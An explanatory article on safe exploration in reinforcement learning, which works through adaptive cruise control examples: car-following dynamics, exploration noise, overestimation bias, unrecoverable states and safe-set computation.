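# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for safety-critical control, with adaptive cruise control as the case study

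## Adaptive cruise control as a learning problem

Safe exploration means letting a controller learn by trial and error while keeping the system it controls within stated safety limits, even during learning. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting, observing the results and collecting a numerical reward. A bad trial in a car can kill someone, whereas one in a board game only wastes a little computing time. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failures can have consequences this serious. Adaptive cruise control, the driver-assistance function that maintains a car's distance from the car ahead, is a small and well-understood safety-critical system, and researchers have tested many of the field's methods on it.

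### What the system senses and commands

Ordinary cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen. Adaptive cruise control does the same on an open road, but slows down to follow slower traffic. Papers call the car with the system the ego vehicle and the car directly in front the lead vehicle. Under the international standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the controller uses the distance to vehicles ahead, the ego vehicle's motion and the driver's commands. A radar, laser scanner or camera supplies the distance. The controller switches automatically between holding the set speed and following. Standardland's *ISO 15622*, a Czech summary of the standard, lists this automatic switching among the minimum functions.

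The controller outputs a demand for acceleration or braking. *Longitudinal Control of Vehicles in Traffic Microsimulation* (2020) describes the usual two-level arrangement, in which an upper level calculates the desired acceleration and a lower level finds the throttle input to produce it. Learning is mostly used at the upper level.

The ISO standard for adaptive cruise control limits how hard the controller may brake. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives the limit as 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises. ISO intends the function for motorways and does not require it to react to stationary or slow-moving objects. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) reports a test in which a controller with a tight deceleration limit failed to slow in time, and the driver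 had to take over at 10 m/s with the gap already unsafe.

### The car-following model

Three numbers describe the situation well enough for most purposes: the gap d between the cars, the relative speed Δv (lead speed minus ego speed, so that a negative value means the gap is closing) and the ego speed v. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, use the model in its simplest form. Time advances in steps of length T. During each step the ego vehicle holds an acceleration u, which is the action, and the lead vehicle holds an acceleration w, which the controller cannot choose and which control engineers therefore call a disturbance. The state at the next step is

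d′ = d + T·Δv + ½T²·(w − u)

Δv′ = Δv + T·(w − u)

v′ = v + T·u

Li and colleagues set T to 0.5 s and allow the ego vehicle accelerations between −3 and 3 m/s². They limit the lead vehicle's acceleration to between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², a range they took from FTP-75, a US test cycle that simulates city driving.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m and neither accelerates, the gap stays the same. If the lead vehicle instead brakes at 1.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s², then w − u is −4.5 m/s², and half a second later the gap is 30 − 0.125 × 4.5 = 29.44 m, the relative speed is −2.25 m/s and the ego speed is 21.5 m/s. The gap has barely changed, but it will keep shrinking until the ego vehicle has braked enough to bring the relative speed back to zero. After four such steps, or two seconds, the gap is 21 m and the ego speed is 26 m/s.

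Other versions of the model keep the same structure and add physics. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, write it in continuous time with wheel force as the action, so that the vehicle's mass and air drag appear explicitly. Including mass matters for a truck, because the same net force produces half as much acceleration at a total weight of 10 tons as at 5 tons. The simple model also assumes that the car reaches the commanded acceleration immediately. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let the actual acceleration approach the commanded one with a time constant of 0.1 s. Their detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius adds a delay of 0.2 s before the command takes effect, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m.

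### Headway and time to collision

Headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, or the time in seconds the ego vehicle would take to reach the lead vehicle's present position. The term can mislead because highway engineers measure it from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, as Green points out in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*. By that definition, a 1.0 s gap behind a 4.7 m long car at 96 km/h is a headway of 1.17 s. The cruise-control literature uses the gap, and the ISO standard calls the result the time gap.

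Most production systems try to keep the time gap to the vehicle ahead constant, so the distance grows in proportion to speed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 2 s for human drivers and 0.8 to 2.2 s in the ISO standard.

Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and path, a definition Green cites from Hayward (1972). In the model, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. It is infinite when the ego vehicle is no faster than the lead vehicle, because the gap is not closing.

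Headway and time to collision can rank the same pair of situations in opposite order. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, 16 m apart, the headway is a short 0.8 s but the time to collision is infinite. If the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a lead vehicle doing 10 m/s, the headway is a comfortable 2.0 s but the time to collision is only 3 s. Braking at 3 m/s², the controller's limit, removes the 20 m/s closing speed over 20² ÷ (2 × 3) = 67 m of gap, more than the 60 m available. The ego vehicle will therefore hit the lead vehicle even if the lead driver never brakes, unless someone brakes harder. Headway measures exposure to what the lead vehicle might do next but ignores any closing already under way, so a safety limit needs more than headway.

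### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner observes the state (here d, Δv and v), chooses an action (the acceleration u), and receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network in current work. The learner seeks the policy with the largest return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Lin and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s step, so a reward 10 s ahead carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

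The reward is where the designer states what good driving is. Li and colleagues want a headway of 1.5 s and use

R = −(d/v − 1.5)² when v is at least 5 m/s

R = −(d − 7.5)² at lower speeds

The lower-speed formula avoids dividing by a speed near zero, and a gap of 7.5 m gives a headway of 1.5 s at 5 m/s. The starting state of the worked example, a 30 m gap at 20 m/s, has the highest possible reward, 0. Half a second later, the headway is 1.37 s and the reward is −0.017.

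This formula penalizes a headway that is half a second too short as much as one that is half a second too long, so 1.0 s and 2.0 s both earn −0.25. Bumper contact at speed, a headway of 0 s, earns −2.25, the same as a headway of 3.0 s. The reward therefore does not distinguish a crash from following too far behind. Li and colleagues define their safety limit separately, as a headway between 1 and 2 s, and use a separate module to enforce it.

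A reward scores one step, while a good action may pay off only later. Many algorithms therefore learn a value estimate, written Q(x, u): the return to expect after taking action u in state x and acting well from then on. The algorithm that Li and colleagues use revises the estimate after each step by blending the old figure with a fresh one,

Q(x, u) ← λ·Q(x, u) + (1 − λ)·(R + γ·max Q(x′, u′))

where x′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions u′ available there, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how much of the old estimate survives. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. The estimate for a given action improves through experience of that action or of similar ones, so a learner that never tries hard acceleration behind a slowing car has little basis for judging it.

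Training is divided into episodes, and the driving state is reset at the start of each one. Li and colleagues take random 30 s segments of the FTP-75 cycle and use them to set the lead vehicle's speed. Lin and colleagues use 20 s episodes with random starting states and train for a million steps. This amounts to 5,000 episodes, or about 28 hours of simulated driving, and took 37 minutes on a desktop computer.

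### What learning offers, and what it competes with

Adaptive cruise control has been on sale since the 1990s without reinforcement learning, so the case for learning has to rest on something existing controllers do badly. *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues, 2023) makes that case for commercial trucks. A truck's weight can double between trips, and traffic and roads vary too. Engineers tune conventional controllers as a compromise across all these conditions, and the controllers' fixed structure limits how far they can adapt over the vehicle's life. A learner doesn't have this constraint and can pursue fuel economy directly, by choosing the gear as well as the torque. In the paper's simulations, the learned controller achieved about 8% more miles per gallon than a conventional one.

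That conventional controller was a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. It takes an error, such as the difference between the actual and desired gap, and outputs a weighted sum of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It is familiar and needs little computation, but it does not predict what the lead vehicle will do.

Model predictive control is the stronger alternative to a learned controller. At every step, the controller uses a model of the car to search for the sequence of accelerations that minimises a cost function over the next few seconds. It applies only the first acceleration, then searches again from the newly measured state. It can enforce hard constraints, which must hold at every moment, by searching only among sequences that satisfy them. Its weaknesses are the computing load and the need to predict the lead vehicle's motion.

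Lin and colleagues compared a learned policy with model predictive control, using the same three-state model and the same cost for both. The cost was made up in equal parts of gap error, control effort and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). When the model matched the simulated car exactly, predictive control looking 5 s ahead came within about 0.1% of the best achievable cost, and the learned policy within 5.8%. Training had covered starting gaps up to 5 m off the desired value. When the tests began 10 to 20 m too close, as after another car cuts in, the learned policy's excess cost rose to 17.2%, while predictive control's did not rise. The learned policy did better on the detailed Prius model with a lead vehicle that sped up and slowed down, which neither controller had been designed for. Predictive control's cost was 52% higher than the learned policy's on a highway cycle, 22%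 higher on an aggressive one and 7.5% higher in the city.

These results support learning less strongly on safety than the totals suggest. Predictive control scored worse mainly because its commands were jerky, but it kept the gap better. On the aggressive cycle, the learned policy came as much as 2.2 m closer than the desired gap, compared with 1.2 m for predictive control, and it also came closer on the other cycles. Lin and colleagues also left out hard constraints, the feature that makes predictive control attractive for a safety-critical task, because the learned policy could not guarantee them.

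Engineers can also combine reinforcement learning with predictive control. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) reviews hybrids in which reinforcement learning tunes the weights inside a predictive controller. Learned cruise controllers have also driven in real highway traffic during a test near Nashville.

### Why the task became a standard test

With so few states, a researcher can plot the whole problem and often compute the right answer. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use a version in which the lead vehicle drives at constant speed. They know exactly from which states a crash is unavoidable, so they can check what their method discovers against the truth, which is rarely possible on a larger system. The task is also a common benchmark for tools that verify neural-network controllers, and it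 is one of the 12 problems in the yearly competition that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Its small size is also a limitation, because deep reinforcement learning is known for handling tasks with many more dimensions, as Lin and colleagues note. Kresse and colleagues name scaling to such systems as the most important remaining challenge.

The safety limit can also be written in one line, but researchers do not all use the same one. Ames and colleagues base theirs on the drivers' "half the speedometer" rule, which means staying 50 m back at 100 km/h, a time gap of 1.8 s. The state from the worked example, 30 m at 20 m/s, satisfies two of the published limits and violates the other two.

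| Work | Stated limit | Permitted gap at 20 m/s | 30 m allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues | no contact | above 0 m | yes |
| Li and colleagues | headway of 1 to 2 s | 20 to 40 m | yes |
| Ames and colleagues | headway of at least 1.8 s | 36 m or more | no |
| Sasaki and colleagues | 10 m plus 1.4 s times ego speed | 38 m or more | no |

A violation rate, the share of steps or episodes that break the limit, therefore means little unless the reader knows which limit the experimenters used. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a car that follows 2.1 s behind the one ahead is in violation, even though nobody is in danger.

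Finally, the task trades performance against safety. Ames and colleagues treat the driver's set speed as a soft goal and the headway as a hard constraint, and the two conflict whenever the lead vehicle is slower than the set speed. The strength of the conflict depends on the reward. Li and colleagues place their 1.5 s target in the middle of the permitted band, so a policy earns no extra reward by approaching the band's limits. Hailemichael and colleagues reward their truck for following closely, to discourage other drivers from cutting in, and that reward term keeps growing as the gap shrinks to zero.

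## Exploration and how it leads to unsafe driving

A learner that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether another action was better. So it sometimes has to try an acceleration that it estimates to be worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but that help the agent learn about its environment.

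Exploration is deliberate, unlike other reasons why a car might speed up at the wrong moment. Sensor noise, for example, is unwanted and lasts as long as the car is on the road. It corrupts what the controller observes, as when the radar reports 32 m and the true gap is 30 m. Exploration noise is added to the command, and the designer can switch it off. *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) defines the command as the policy's output plus noise during training, and the policy's output alone in use.

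An exploring program that accelerates towards the car ahead may be doing exactly what the programmer intended, in which case there is no software fault to fix. Exploration is also a separate problem from a badly chosen reward, such as one that scores a crash the same as following too far behind. Such a reward causes unsafe driving even after exploration has stopped, and replacing it with a perfect one would not make the trial actions any safer.

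### How the learner picks a trial action

The simplest method is epsilon-greedy choice, where epsilon (ε) is a small probability fixed by the designer. Li and colleagues use it for their cruise controller. Without their safety module, each 0.5 s step runs as follows:

1. The program observes the state.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below ε, it picks an acceleration at random from a fixed grid, with equal chances for all.
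4. Otherwise it picks the acceleration with the highest estimated value Q.
5. The car carries out the action, and the program stores the result for revising Q.

Many newer algorithms use a policy network that outputs a single acceleration, and designers usually make them explore by adding noise to that output. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) add Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to the action at each step. If an action range of −1 to 1 represents −3 to 3 m/s², the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s², and about 95% of commands lie within 0.6 m/s² of the policy's choice. Noise of this size almost never causes a jump from gentle braking to full acceleration, as epsilon-greedy selection can. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) still explores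 by adding noise to the action.

Some designers make the noise persist from one step to the next. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) does this for physical tasks with inertia, using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which the noise n changes according to

n′ = (1 − μT)·n + σ√T·z

where T is the step length, z is a fresh Gaussian draw, σ sets the size of the noise and μ sets how fast it fades. If μT is 0.1, nine-tenths of the present noise carries over into the next step. The reason for doing this is that a heavy object smooths out isolated pushes. *Learning Control for Air Hockey Striking using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls epsilon-greedy choice inefficient in physical systems for the same reason. Fujimoto and colleagues, however, found no performance benefit from persistent noise on their simulated robots.

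### How dangerous the random actions are

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the grid is spaced at 1 m/s², which gives seven accelerations from −3 to 3 m/s². An hour has 7,200 steps, so the car takes an average of 720 random actions an hour, or one every five seconds. About 103 of them are full acceleration.

A single exploratory acceleration does little harm. If both vehicles start at the same speed and the lead vehicle holds it, accelerating at 3 m/s² for half a second closes the gap by ½ × 0.5² × 3 = 0.375 m and leaves the ego vehicle 1.5 m/s too fast. If the learner brakes fully in the next step, it removes that excess speed, but the gap closes by another 0.375 m, for a total of 0.75 m.

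A crash requires several such steps in a row. If the gap is 30 m and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, six steps of full acceleration reduce the gap to 16.5 m and produce a closing speed of 9 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² removes that closing speed within 13.5 m, so the car just avoids a crash. After seven steps, the gap is 11.6 m and the closing speed is 10.5 m/s. Braking then needs 18.4 m, so the controller can no longer prevent a crash. The chance that seven given steps are all random and all full acceleration is (0.1 × 1/7)⁷, or about 1 in 8 trillion. At 7,200 steps an hour, that happens about once in 130,000 years of continuous driving.

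This figure assumes a steady lead vehicle. If the lead vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s² throughout, four steps are enough. Four random full accelerations in a row occur about once in 3,300 hours, and they would have to coincide with several seconds of braking by the lead vehicle. A single random full acceleration can break a headway limit. A car 20.2 m behind the lead vehicle at 20 m/s is just inside Li and colleagues' 1 s limit, and one such acceleration reduces its headway to 0.92 s. Epsilon-greedy choice can therefore produce a high violation rate without the car ever coming near a crash.

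Exploration researchers regard the rarity of long runs as a defect. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) points out that the probability of moving consistently in any direction falls exponentially with the number of steps. In the paper's grid-world test, a learner with ε of 0.5 or less hardly ever left a narrow band around its usual path. Holding each random action for a random length of time improved exploration on a large set of tasks. On a road, this method would remove the protection that the rarity of long runs provides. If every random action lasted seven steps, the car would start a seven-step run of full acceleration about 64 times an hour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already warned that exploration with a coherent plan over longer periods could do more harm than random actions.

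The protection also depends on a sensible policy acting between the random steps, and there may be no such policy at the start of training. Fujimoto and colleagues begin with 1,000 or 10,000 purely random steps, depending on the task. At 0.5 s a step, 10,000 steps would be 83 minutes of driving. With accelerations drawn at random from the seven-value grid, the gap has a standard deviation of about 26 m after 10 s. A car that starts 30 m behind a steady lead vehicle has at least a one in eight chance of colliding with it within those 10 s.

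Even later in training, random choice of this kind never rules out a bad action, as *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) notes, so the 103 full accelerations an hour continue until the designer lowers ε. The value estimates also ignore these random actions. Li and colleagues' update assumes that the learner will take the best action at the next step, so the estimates don't reward keeping extra distance in case the next action is random. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that the SARSA algorithm tends to produce safer policies because it updates from the action the learner actually takes next.

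### The overvalued action

A wrong estimate is much more dangerous than a random action. Suppose the learner overvalues full acceleration in every state between a 30 m gap and a crash. It then accelerates fully in the 90% of steps when it chooses greedily, and in one-seventh of the rest. The chance of seven full accelerations in a row rises from 1 in 8 trillion to 53%. Setting ε to zero would raise it to 100%, because only random actions interrupt the run. Strictly speaking, the learner is exploiting a false estimate rather than exploring.

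Such errors are to be expected, because greedy choice favours them. If seven actions are equally good and each estimate contains some random error, the highest estimate is probably one with a large upward error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) quotes a bound from Thrun and Schwartz (1993): with m actions and errors spread evenly between −e and e, the updated value can be too high by as much as

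γe(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With seven actions, errors of up to 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the upward bias is 0.74. This is about three times the penalty that Li and colleagues' reward gives for one step at a 1.0 s headway. A finer grid of 61 accelerations raises the bias to 0.96. The paper adds that estimation errors from any source can cause it. According to *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021), the bias also degrades exploration, because an epsilon-greedy learner tends to choose the actions with the larger biases.

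Fujimoto and colleagues found the same overestimation bias in algorithms with a policy network. They compared one such algorithm's value estimates with its actual returns on two simulated walking tasks, and the estimates were clearly too high. They describe a feedback loop in which a poor action receives a high value because of an estimation error, and the next policy update reinforces that action. They reduced the bias by training two value networks and using the lower of the two estimates. Underestimating an action's value does less damage than overestimating it, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates. However, this method gives the learner no information about actions it has never tried.

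Experience corrects an overvalued action, but in car-following the correction comes late. In the seven-step run, Li and colleagues' reward after the first full acceleration is −0.015, almost perfect. It falls below −1 only after the seventh, when the crash is already unavoidable. Their learner also refits its value network only after a batch of 30 s drives, so a wrong estimate persists at least until the end of the current drive.

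Some methods deliberately overvalue untried actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* names R-max, which treats whatever the learner has not yet explored as promising. This is an efficient way to search a maze, but in a car it would mean testing full acceleration at a 5 m gap because the learner had not tried it there.

### The argument against unrestricted learning on the road

The case for safe exploration rests on three premises:

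1. The learner does not know in advance which actions are bad.
2. It can find out only by trying them.
3. Some trials on a road are irreversible.

If all three hold, a learner that is free to try anything will eventually do irreparable harm. Epsilon-greedy choice supports this claim in principle. Dabney and colleagues note that it gives every sequence of actions some chance of occurring, and that proofs that a learner will find the best policy rely on this kind of guarantee. One such sequence is the seven-step run into the car ahead. But a wait of 130,000 years for that run is a weak reason to worry, and the argument is much stronger when it rests on actions the learner overvalues.

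Every method of safe exploration removes at least one of the premises. One premise is that the learner starts out ignorant, and the designer can remove it by supplying prior knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. In cruise control, the equivalent of the book is the car-following model, which predicts the crash with a few lines of arithmetic. A ready-made starting policy also supplies prior knowledge, but it has to suit the task. Li and colleagues started with a controller that held a 2.5 s headway, outside their allowed range of 1 to 2 s. Their learner without a safety module often violated this limit at first, which they attributed to the starting controller, so those early violations are weak evidence about the danger of exploring.

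García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that good initial knowledge is enough, because later exploration leads to states it does not cover. But they also consider outside knowledge indispensable, because a learner that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it bad.

A learner can avoid trying actions on the road by training in a simulator, where a crash harms no one, or on recordings of human driving, where people have already tried the actions. But many real-world problems lack a sufficiently faithful simulator, as Yang (2023) notes in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Learning from recordings depends on the quality of the demonstrations, as García and Fernández point out. It also leaves open what to do in states missing from the demonstrations, and recordings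 of careful drivers rarely include the last second before a crash.

A safety filter blocks any action from which the car could not recover, so the remaining premise is false for the trials it lets through. The designer needs some model of the car to build the filter, so this approach also relies on prior knowledge.

A human supervisor could in theory do the same job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* objects that exploratory actions may be too many or too fast for a person to judge. A random half-second action every five seconds fits that description. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) adds evidence from two accidents with self-driving vehicles, which it attributes mainly to people's failure to engage with the safety features. It also reports that US investigators blamed one company's "inadequate safety culture".

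### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

The problem is older than deep learning. García and Fernández trace the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959, and work on risk-averse reinforcement learning to the 1990s. Their survey divides the field into methods that change the objective the learner maximises and methods that keep the objective but change how the learner explores.

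García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger (1994) that shows how changing the objective can change which policy a learner picks. A risky policy has an expected return of 311 and a cautious one 310, leaving aside a small later reward that is the same for both. In the worst case, the risky policy earns only 44, while the cautious one still earns 310. A learner that maximises the average therefore picks the risky policy, and one that maximises the worst case picks the cautious one. Maximising the worst case can make a learner too cautious, and Gaskett (2003) found one such learner extremely pessimistic. Other methods that change the objective penalise variance or limit an expected cost. García and Fernández object that such limits do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

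For exploration, García and Fernández's survey lists initial knowledge, demonstrations, advice from a teacher and risk measures that guide the choice of action. Their earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), presents a method of this type. It copies a safe but mediocre controller and adds small amounts of Gaussian noise to its actions. The designer sets the amount of noise according to how much risk they will accept. Without noise, the system never crashes but also never improves. The program also stores known states, and the original controller takes over when the current state is too far from all of them. García and Fernández tested the method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. In the survey, they concede that the handover may come too late, because the state must already be unfamiliar enough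 to trigger it.

Changing a learner's objective and restricting its exploration are not fully separate approaches, because a learner with a different objective will also explore differently, but the distinction helps in deciding what a vehicle needs. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a changed objective may suit robots that can tolerate a few failures, but that where a single failure is unacceptable, the designer has to restrict exploration. Their learner practised turning at a simulated junction while a prediction module blocked any action that might lead to a collision, and it had no collisions. This result depends on other drivers behaving predictably and not trying to cause a crash.

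*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focuses on harder cases than car following, but it acknowledges that designers can often hard-code a way to avoid danger, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which they could hardly do for an agent running a power grid. Cruise control is closer to the helicopter case, since the main danger is a collision with the car ahead. But a fixed minimum distance is not a safe rule, because the distance needed depends on the closing speed. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² and the lead vehicle holds its speed, 15 m is enough at a closing speed of 9 m/s but too little at 10 m/s.

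## Safe, unsafe and unrecoverable states

The simplest safety rule forbids any action that would take the car directly into an unsafe state, meaning one that breaks the stated limit. This rule is too weak because a car can be within the limit and still have no sequence of actions that would keep it there.

### When a crash becomes unavoidable

Take the loosest possible limit, under which only contact between the cars is unsafe, and return to the run of full accelerations behind a steady lead vehicle, which began with both cars at 20 m/s, 30 m apart. The last chance to brake came during the seventh half-second step. To find the exact moment, let the ego vehicle accelerate at 3 m/s² for t seconds. The closing speed is then 3t, the gap is 30 − 1.5t² and braking at 3 m/s² takes 1.5t² metres, so the controller can still prevent a crash as long as

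30 − 1.5t² ≥ 1.5t²

This holds until t = √10, or about 3.2 s, when the gap is 15 m and the closing speed is 9.5 m/s. If the ego vehicle kept accelerating, the cars would touch at t ≈ 4.5 s. So for the last 1.3 s before contact, every state meets the limit, but only the lead driver could prevent the crash, by speeding up.

A program that checks only the next state would brake far too late to avoid a collision. With 0.5 s steps, it allows full acceleration until 4 s, when the gap is 6 m and the closing speed is 12 m/s. It then rejects further acceleration and brakes fully. Half a second later the gap is 0.4 m, which still passes the check, but moments after that the ego vehicle hits the lead vehicle at about 10 m/s.

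The deadline comes sooner if the lead vehicle also brakes. Suppose the lead vehicle holds its speed while the ego vehicle accelerates, then brakes at 1.5 m/s² from the moment the ego vehicle starts to brake. The closing speed falls by only 1.5 m/s each second, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of 3t² metres instead of 1.5t². The deadline comes after about 2.6 s, when the gap is 20 m.

The deadline also depends on how hard the controller may brake. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) gives typical comfort limits of two or three tenths of gravity, about 2 to 3 m/s², well below what a car can do. Almost all cars with adaptive cruise control therefore have a warning or an emergency braking system for when comfortable braking is not enough. If the lead vehicle holds its speed, braking at 6 m/s² moves the deadline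 from 3.2 s to 3.7 s, so a state that is unrecoverable within the cruise controller's limits may still be recoverable with harder braking.

### Exact definitions

Three definitions capture these differences. Each depends on a stated limit, a set U of permitted actions and a set W of allowed disturbances.

- An **unsafe state** breaks the limit now.
- An **unrecoverable state** is one from which no permitted actions, even chosen step by step in response to events, can rule out reaching an unsafe state later.
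- A **safe set** is a set of states, all within the limit, in which permitted actions can keep the system for ever, whatever the allowed disturbance does.

A state is unrecoverable if a collision cannot be ruled out, even if one is unlikely. In the example, a state reached after 2.8 s is unrecoverable because the lead driver might brake, though most of the time the driver won't and there will be no collision. A state reached after 3.5 s is unrecoverable even if the lead vehicle doesn't brake.

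Control engineers call this idea invariance. Ames and colleagues call a set forward invariant when every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Invariance depends on the controller, so a safe set is one that some permitted controller can make forward invariant. The set of all states with a positive gap to the car ahead is not safe, because some of those states lead to a crash under every controller.

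### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Li and colleagues find the unrecoverable states by starting from the unsafe ones and working backwards. X₀ is the set of unsafe states, and each further round computes

Xₖ = X₀ ∪ {x : for every u in U, some w in W takes x into Xₖ₋₁}

The first round adds the states from which, whatever permitted action the controller takes, some disturbance can make the next state unsafe. Each later round adds the states from which, whatever permitted action it takes, some disturbance can move the system into the set found so far. Xₖ therefore contains exactly the states from which the controller cannot rule out a violation within k steps. Each set contains the one before it, and X∞ is their limit.

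In the formula, the controller picks its acceleration first, without knowing what the lead driver will do, and the lead driver may then respond in the worst possible way. A guarantee has to cover this worst case even if the lead driver isn't hostile.

For the no-contact limit, the sets can be worked out by hand. The best action is full braking at 3 m/s² and the worst disturbance is lead braking at 1.5 m/s². If the gap is d and the closing speed is c, the gap after t seconds is d − ct + 0.75t². A state belongs to Xₖ if this reaches zero at one of the first k steps. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, with the lead vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the set grows as follows:

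| Rounds | Time covered | Gaps in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | up to 4.8 m |
| 2 | 1 s | up to 9.3 m |
| 4 | 2 s | up to 17.0 m |
| 10 | 5 s | up to 31.3 m |
| 13 or more | 6.5 s or more | up to 33.3 m |

At this closing speed, the boundary stops moving after 13 rounds because full braking has by then almost matched the cars' speeds. Higher closing speeds require more rounds.

Everything outside X∞ forms the largest safe set there is. To see why no larger one exists, suppose that a safe set contained a state from X₃. Whatever the controller did, some behaviour of the lead vehicle could take the car into X₂, then into X₁ and then into X₀, so the controller could not keep the car in the set after all. In the other direction, take any state outside X∞. If every action from it left open a step into X∞, a later round would have added that state. So at least one action keeps the car outside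 X∞ whatever the lead vehicle does, and the same is true of the next state, and the next. Size matters for learning, because the learner can try only what the set allows, and Li and colleagues note that the quality of the learned policy depends heavily on it. (A safety filter uses the set by passing only actions that keep the car inside it.)

### Stopping early

Because a computer cannot run infinitely many rounds, Li and colleagues stop after ten, which cover 5 s of driving, and treat every state outside X₁₀ as safe. This can classify unsafe states as safe. In the table, for example, a gap of 32 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s lies outside X₁₀, although full braking cannot rule out contact a little over 5 s later. A state outside X₁₀ guarantees that ten safe steps are possible, but after the first step only nine are still guaranteed. A controller required to stay outside X₁₀ can therefore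 reach a state where no action keeps it outside. This problem disappears if the sets have stopped growing by the tenth round.

Some of the same researchers later built a method that instead errs by leaving out safe states. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, choose a fixed backup controller, then start from a set of states known to be safe and work outwards. The starting set could be steady following at a comfortable gap, with enough margin for the backup controller to hold the car there. The algorithm adds a state if it meets the limit and the backup controller's next step leads into the set under every allowed disturbance. If the computation stops early, some safe states are missing, which reduces performance but not safety. The result also depends on the backup controller. If it brakes too gently, the algorithm will reject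 states from which harder braking could have kept the car safe. The method also works on a finite grid of states, so for a real car it is only as accurate as the grid.

### Three definitions of safety

The recursion works for any limit, and different limits give very different safe sets. The no-contact limit gives the smallest distances. As long as both cars are still moving when their speeds match, the required gap is c²/3 metres. This is zero at equal speeds, so a car a few centimetres behind another at 20 m/s counts as safe if it brakes at full strength the instant the lead vehicle does, although nobody would accept that gap on a road.

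A minimum headway of 1 s requires a gap in metres at least equal to the ego speed in metres per second. Braking at 3 m/s² reduces this required gap by 3 m every second, so a car that meets the limit when it starts braking will not break it if the closing speed c is at most 3 m/s. At higher closing speeds, the car needs an extra (c − 3)²/3 metres. In the example, with the lead vehicle braking once the ego vehicle does, the headway limit becomes impossible to keep after 1.62 s and the car would break it at 1.77 s. This interval is only 0.15 s, compared with 1.9 s for the no-contact limit, because a headway limit already includes most of the safety margin.

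By this formula, ten rounds are enough for the 1 s limit if the closing speed is at most 10.5 m/s, because the critical moment then comes within 5 s. A car travelling at 30 m/s that approaches one travelling at 15 m/s needs a gap of 78 m, but the ten-round calculation accepts 71 m.

The recursion applies in the same way to the upper headway limit of 2 s set by Li and colleagues. If the ego vehicle is 38 m behind at 20 m/s and the lead vehicle is doing 30 m/s, no permitted acceleration can keep the headway below 2 s, so the state is unrecoverable even though the lead vehicle is driving away.

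The third definition is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It starts from the stopping distances of the two cars. The lead vehicle may brake to a halt at up to b₁. The ego vehicle may go on accelerating at up to a during a response time ρ, and then brakes at b₂ or harder. The required gap is

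d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b₂) − v₁²/(2b₁)

or zero if the result is negative, where v is the ego speed and v₁ the lead speed. The first three terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the lead vehicle covers.

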